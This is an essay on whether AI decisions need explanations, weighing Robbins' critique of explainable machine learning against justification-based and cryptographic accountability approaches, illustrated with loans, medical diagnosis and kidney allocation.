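Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the demand for explanation should apply to decisions that could harm someone, whoever or whatever makes them, rather than to AI in general. He expects his daughter to explain herself if she hits her brother, but not if she suddenly starts dancing. It would be silly to conclude from the first case that children in general must be explicable. Refusing a loan therefore needs an explanation, but flagging a card payment as suspicious doesn't, because the customer can simply confirm that she made it.

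Robbins would also exempt a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that it can't cause harm, since a patient it misses would have been no better off without it. He admits in a footnote that operators might start to assume nothing is wrong whenever the program is silent. If that happened, an explanation of the program's verdicts would be less useful than a record of how operators performed before and after they started using the program.

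For decisions that do need explaining, Robbins presents a dilemma, which he compares to the one in Joseph Heller's *Catch-22*:

1. An explanation gives someone control over a system's decision only if she can tell whether the considerations it mentions are acceptable.
2. If she can't tell, the explanation gives her no grounds to accept or overrule the decision.
3. If she can tell, she already knows which considerations are acceptable.
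4. In that case, programmers could write those considerations into an ordinary program that people can read, and nobody needed machine learning.
5. So for these decisions, explainable machine learning is either no help or unnecessary.

If a system refused a loan because of the applicant's height and the skin colour of her neighbours, a loan officer would reject the decision. The officer would accept an approval based on low debt and a high income relative to rent, but could have given the programmers those criteria at the start. Robbins allows that an explanation might reveal something new, such as a link between a particular eye colour and a disease. Researchers would have to test that discovery before anyone relied on it, and could then add it to an ordinary program.

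Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A law school might decide to consider only grades and an admission test. Suppose one applicant has 90 for grades and 70 on the test, and another has 75 and 88. If grades and the test count equally, the second applicant wins by 81.5 to 80. If grades count for 60 per cent, the first wins by 82 to 80.2. The school can use machine learning on data from past students to find which weighting best predicts success.

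This weakens step 4 less than it appears to. Once a machine has learned two weights, the school can print them in its prospectus, so Robbins still gets a program that people can read. The reply is stronger when hundreds of considerations interact, because there may be no short formula for weighing them.

A simpler problem with the same step is that recognising a bad reason is much easier than listing all the good ones. A teacher can usually tell a decent excuse from a poor one, but she couldn't write out every decent excuse in advance. The loan officer may be in the same position, in which case an explanation could help her catch an unacceptable decision even though she could never have specified the whole system. But the explanation has to be true, and post hoc explanations often aren't reliable enough.

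Robbins (2025) now emphasizes this point in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, where he compares accepting such an explanation to accepting a translation from German without knowing any German. He also thinks that many outputs don't need explaining because people can check them. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, for example, a doctor will take a biopsy. Nobody can check in this way that a program has found the best candidate for a job. For those cases, he recommends avoiding black boxes wherever people need to interpret the result.

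However, biopsies check only the moles that the program flags. Suppose the program examines 1,000 moles, of which 20 are malignant, and flags 60, including 18 of the malignant ones. The biopsies will show that the other 42 were false alarms. But nobody biopsies the 940 moles the program cleared, so the two missed cancers will be found only if someone keeps track of those patients.

In his earlier paper, Robbins noted that a program of this kind did worse on dark skin, and treated this as a performance fault unrelated to explanation. He is probably right, but doctors then need to see its results separately for each skin type. Robbins doesn't object to this. He distinguished explanation from openness about training data and other parts of a system's development, and wrote that one can favour such openness without requiring AI to be explicable.

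### Good reasons in place of true causes

Babic and colleagues would rather ask whether a decision was justified than what caused it. They rely on a distinction between *motivating* reasons, which move someone to act, and *normative* reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one of their examples, a man who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease gives blood because the donation service will test it, which saves him a trip to the doctor. His motive fully explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since he has put patients at risk.

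Babic and colleagues apply this to two medical systems. One is a black box that predicts when a patient will die, loosely based on a Stanford neural network that used health records to predict death within 3 to 12 months. For them, an important question is whether doctors should tell the patient at all, given how the news might affect the rest of her life. Knowing how the program arrived at its date wouldn't make that easier to decide, but knowing how often such forecasts are wrong might. For example, if 30 in 100 patients with the same forecast were still alive a year after the predicted date, she and her doctor would have good reason to treat it cautiously.

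The other system decides who gets a kidney. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue of 100 people in which the first 50 places go to White patients aged 51 to 60, all in poor health, and the rest go to Black patients aged 21 to 30, all in good health. A Black patient in 57th place asks why he is there. A list of the inputs that lowered his score wouldn't tell him whether he *should* be there. Answering that requires moral reasons, such as how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many good years it would add, and perhaps a rule that race must never count, whatever the consequences. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how this queue could be justified.

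Whether AI ethics could rest on something other than transparency may be a harder question than some suggest. If kidneys should go to the patients who would gain the most years, the queue is in roughly the reverse of the right order. If they should go to the sickest patients, older patients come first, and the racial pattern could be a by-product. Choosing between these rules is a moral question that disclosure can't answer, but patients also need to know which rule the hospital used.

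Babic and colleagues also consider the defence that the hospital drew lots. A fair draw would put all 50 White patients first about once in 10^29 attempts, so this defence would need very good evidence that the draw took place as described.

They compare their approach to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't try to find out what actually motivated her. They allow an exception if she took a bribe. Discrimination is a much more common exception. Courts often have to decide whether an employer acted on its stated reason, because a respectable reason can hide a discriminatory one. A hospital could write an excellent justification for a patient queue that its software had ordered by race. To catch this, someone would have to compare how the system treats similar patients of different races, or rerun it with the patients' race changed.

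Causes matter again when a rule has unexpected results. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. The rule may still be fair if the White patients really are sicker, but it probably isn't if the hospital's tests tend to miss illness in Black patients. Even an imperfect explanation could help here. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI. Babic and colleagues themselves hold that justifications should be transparent and accessible, and that a hospital that changes its rule midway should announce the change and explain it.

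### Proving that an organisation followed its rule

A justification for a rule means little if the organisation didn't apply that rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) calls the property people want *procedural regularity*, which means that the organisation announces a set of rules and applies them consistently in every case.

"Accountable Algorithms" argues that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Readers can't tell whether the published program is the one that ran, and with machine learning the code may reveal how the model learned but not what it learned. Even a published log might not match what the program did. Secrecy is also sometimes justified, since a tax office that revealed exactly how it chose returns to audit would help people cheat.

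Their solution uses two tools from cryptography. One is a *commitment*, which Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* compares to a sealed envelope. Before it decides any applications, the bank seals its rule in an envelope and displays the envelope publicly. Nobody can see inside, and the bank can't swap the contents later. In practice, the envelope is a short string of characters calculated from the rule and a random number. The random number stops outsiders from finding the rule by checking whether their guesses produce the same string.

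The other tool is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces people that a statement about the contents is true without telling them anything else. Suppose the bank is happy to publish its rule, twice income minus three times debt, but must keep applicants' finances private. Write C(*m*) for a commitment to the number *m*. With some kinds of commitment, anyone can multiply C(*a*) by C(*b*) and get C(*a* + *b*) without opening either. It follows that

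C(income)² ÷ C(debt)³ = C(2 × income − 3 × debt) = C(score).

An outsider who has only the sealed income and the sealed debt can therefore calculate the sealed score. The bank then proves in zero knowledge that this score is below 50, so its rule required a refusal. The outsider never learns that the applicant earns 40,000, owes 15,000 and scored 35. The same idea works if the bank also wants to keep its rule secret, but it requires much more computation.

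Kroll and colleagues use these tools to redesign the American diversity visa lottery, which selects people at random for the chance to immigrate. In 2011 the State Department had to cancel the lottery's results because a programming error caused most of the winners to be picked from the first two days of entries. A proof that the program had been run faithfully would have missed this error, because the program itself was wrong. The department would also have needed to prove that the draw was random, for instance by committing to a secret number in advance and combining it with a public number drawn later.

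Kroll and colleagues point out that a rule can be applied consistently and still be a bad rule. Wrong data are just as much of a problem. The morning after its faulty update, the bank could have produced a valid proof for every refusal, because it had applied its rule to the incomes in its records. The proof wouldn't have shown an applicant that the income recorded for her was wrong.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes a similar scheme for surveillance. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to each surveillance action, prove that their conduct was consistent and jointly calculate totals. The public could learn how much surveillance there was, while suspects learned nothing about their own cases. Proofs about AI models are more difficult. In an article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the designers of an early system for proving facts about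 how a model was trained report that it needed a lot of computation. It had so far handled only logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model.

### Do people ask more of machines than of each other?

Several of these proposals reflect a suspicion that critics hold AI to a standard no human could meet. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that much human decision-making is opaque too, and that people overestimate how much they can learn from one another's explanations. A manager who says she hired someone for his experience gives a reason without describing what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues thought regulators should require the same sort of reason from algorithms, and no more. In 2022 Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people, and applied their argument to automated transport.

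There are decent reasons to treat unexplained decisions by people and by programs differently. A doctor who can't say why she suspected meningitis was trained by teachers and colleagues, and others can examine the norms she learned from them. A program may share none of that background. It may also repeat the same mistake in a million cases, far more than a bad judge could hear.

Asking more of machines is also often more practical than asking more of people. An auditor can change an applicant's sex and run the bank's model again, but nobody can make a judge forget a trial and hear it again with a different defendant. Kroll and colleagues argue that human decision-makers' biases are hard to find and remove, whereas designers can state in advance what a program should do and check afterwards that it does.

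These are good reasons to demand more records and more tests from machines than from people. They are much weaker reasons to demand more insight into machines' inner workings, since people's are also hard to read. A regulator who applies the higher standard should check what replaces a system that fails it, because nobody is better off if the bank goes back to a loan officer who keeps no notes and dislikes lending to women.

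### What the bank would still have to disclose

None of these alternatives would let the bank keep everything to itself.

| What the bank relies on | What somebody outside would need | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Tested reliability | The task, the applicants in the test, error rates for each group, the version tested | How the model works |
| A rule people can read | The rule and the applicant's own data | Other applicants' data |
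| Justification | The criteria, the reasons for them, the pattern of results | The model's calculations |
| Cryptographic proof | A commitment made beforehand, a proof for each decision, the applicant's own data | The rule and other applicants' data |

AI ethics can often do without explanations of a model's inner workings, and sometimes without published test results, because a regulator could see them on everyone else's behalf. But it still needs some transparency, because each alternative works only if somebody outside the bank has the information it depends on. Choosing between the alternatives therefore means choosing what to disclose and to whom. A bank would choose badly if it could explain every refusal but had never counted how many good borrowers it turned away.
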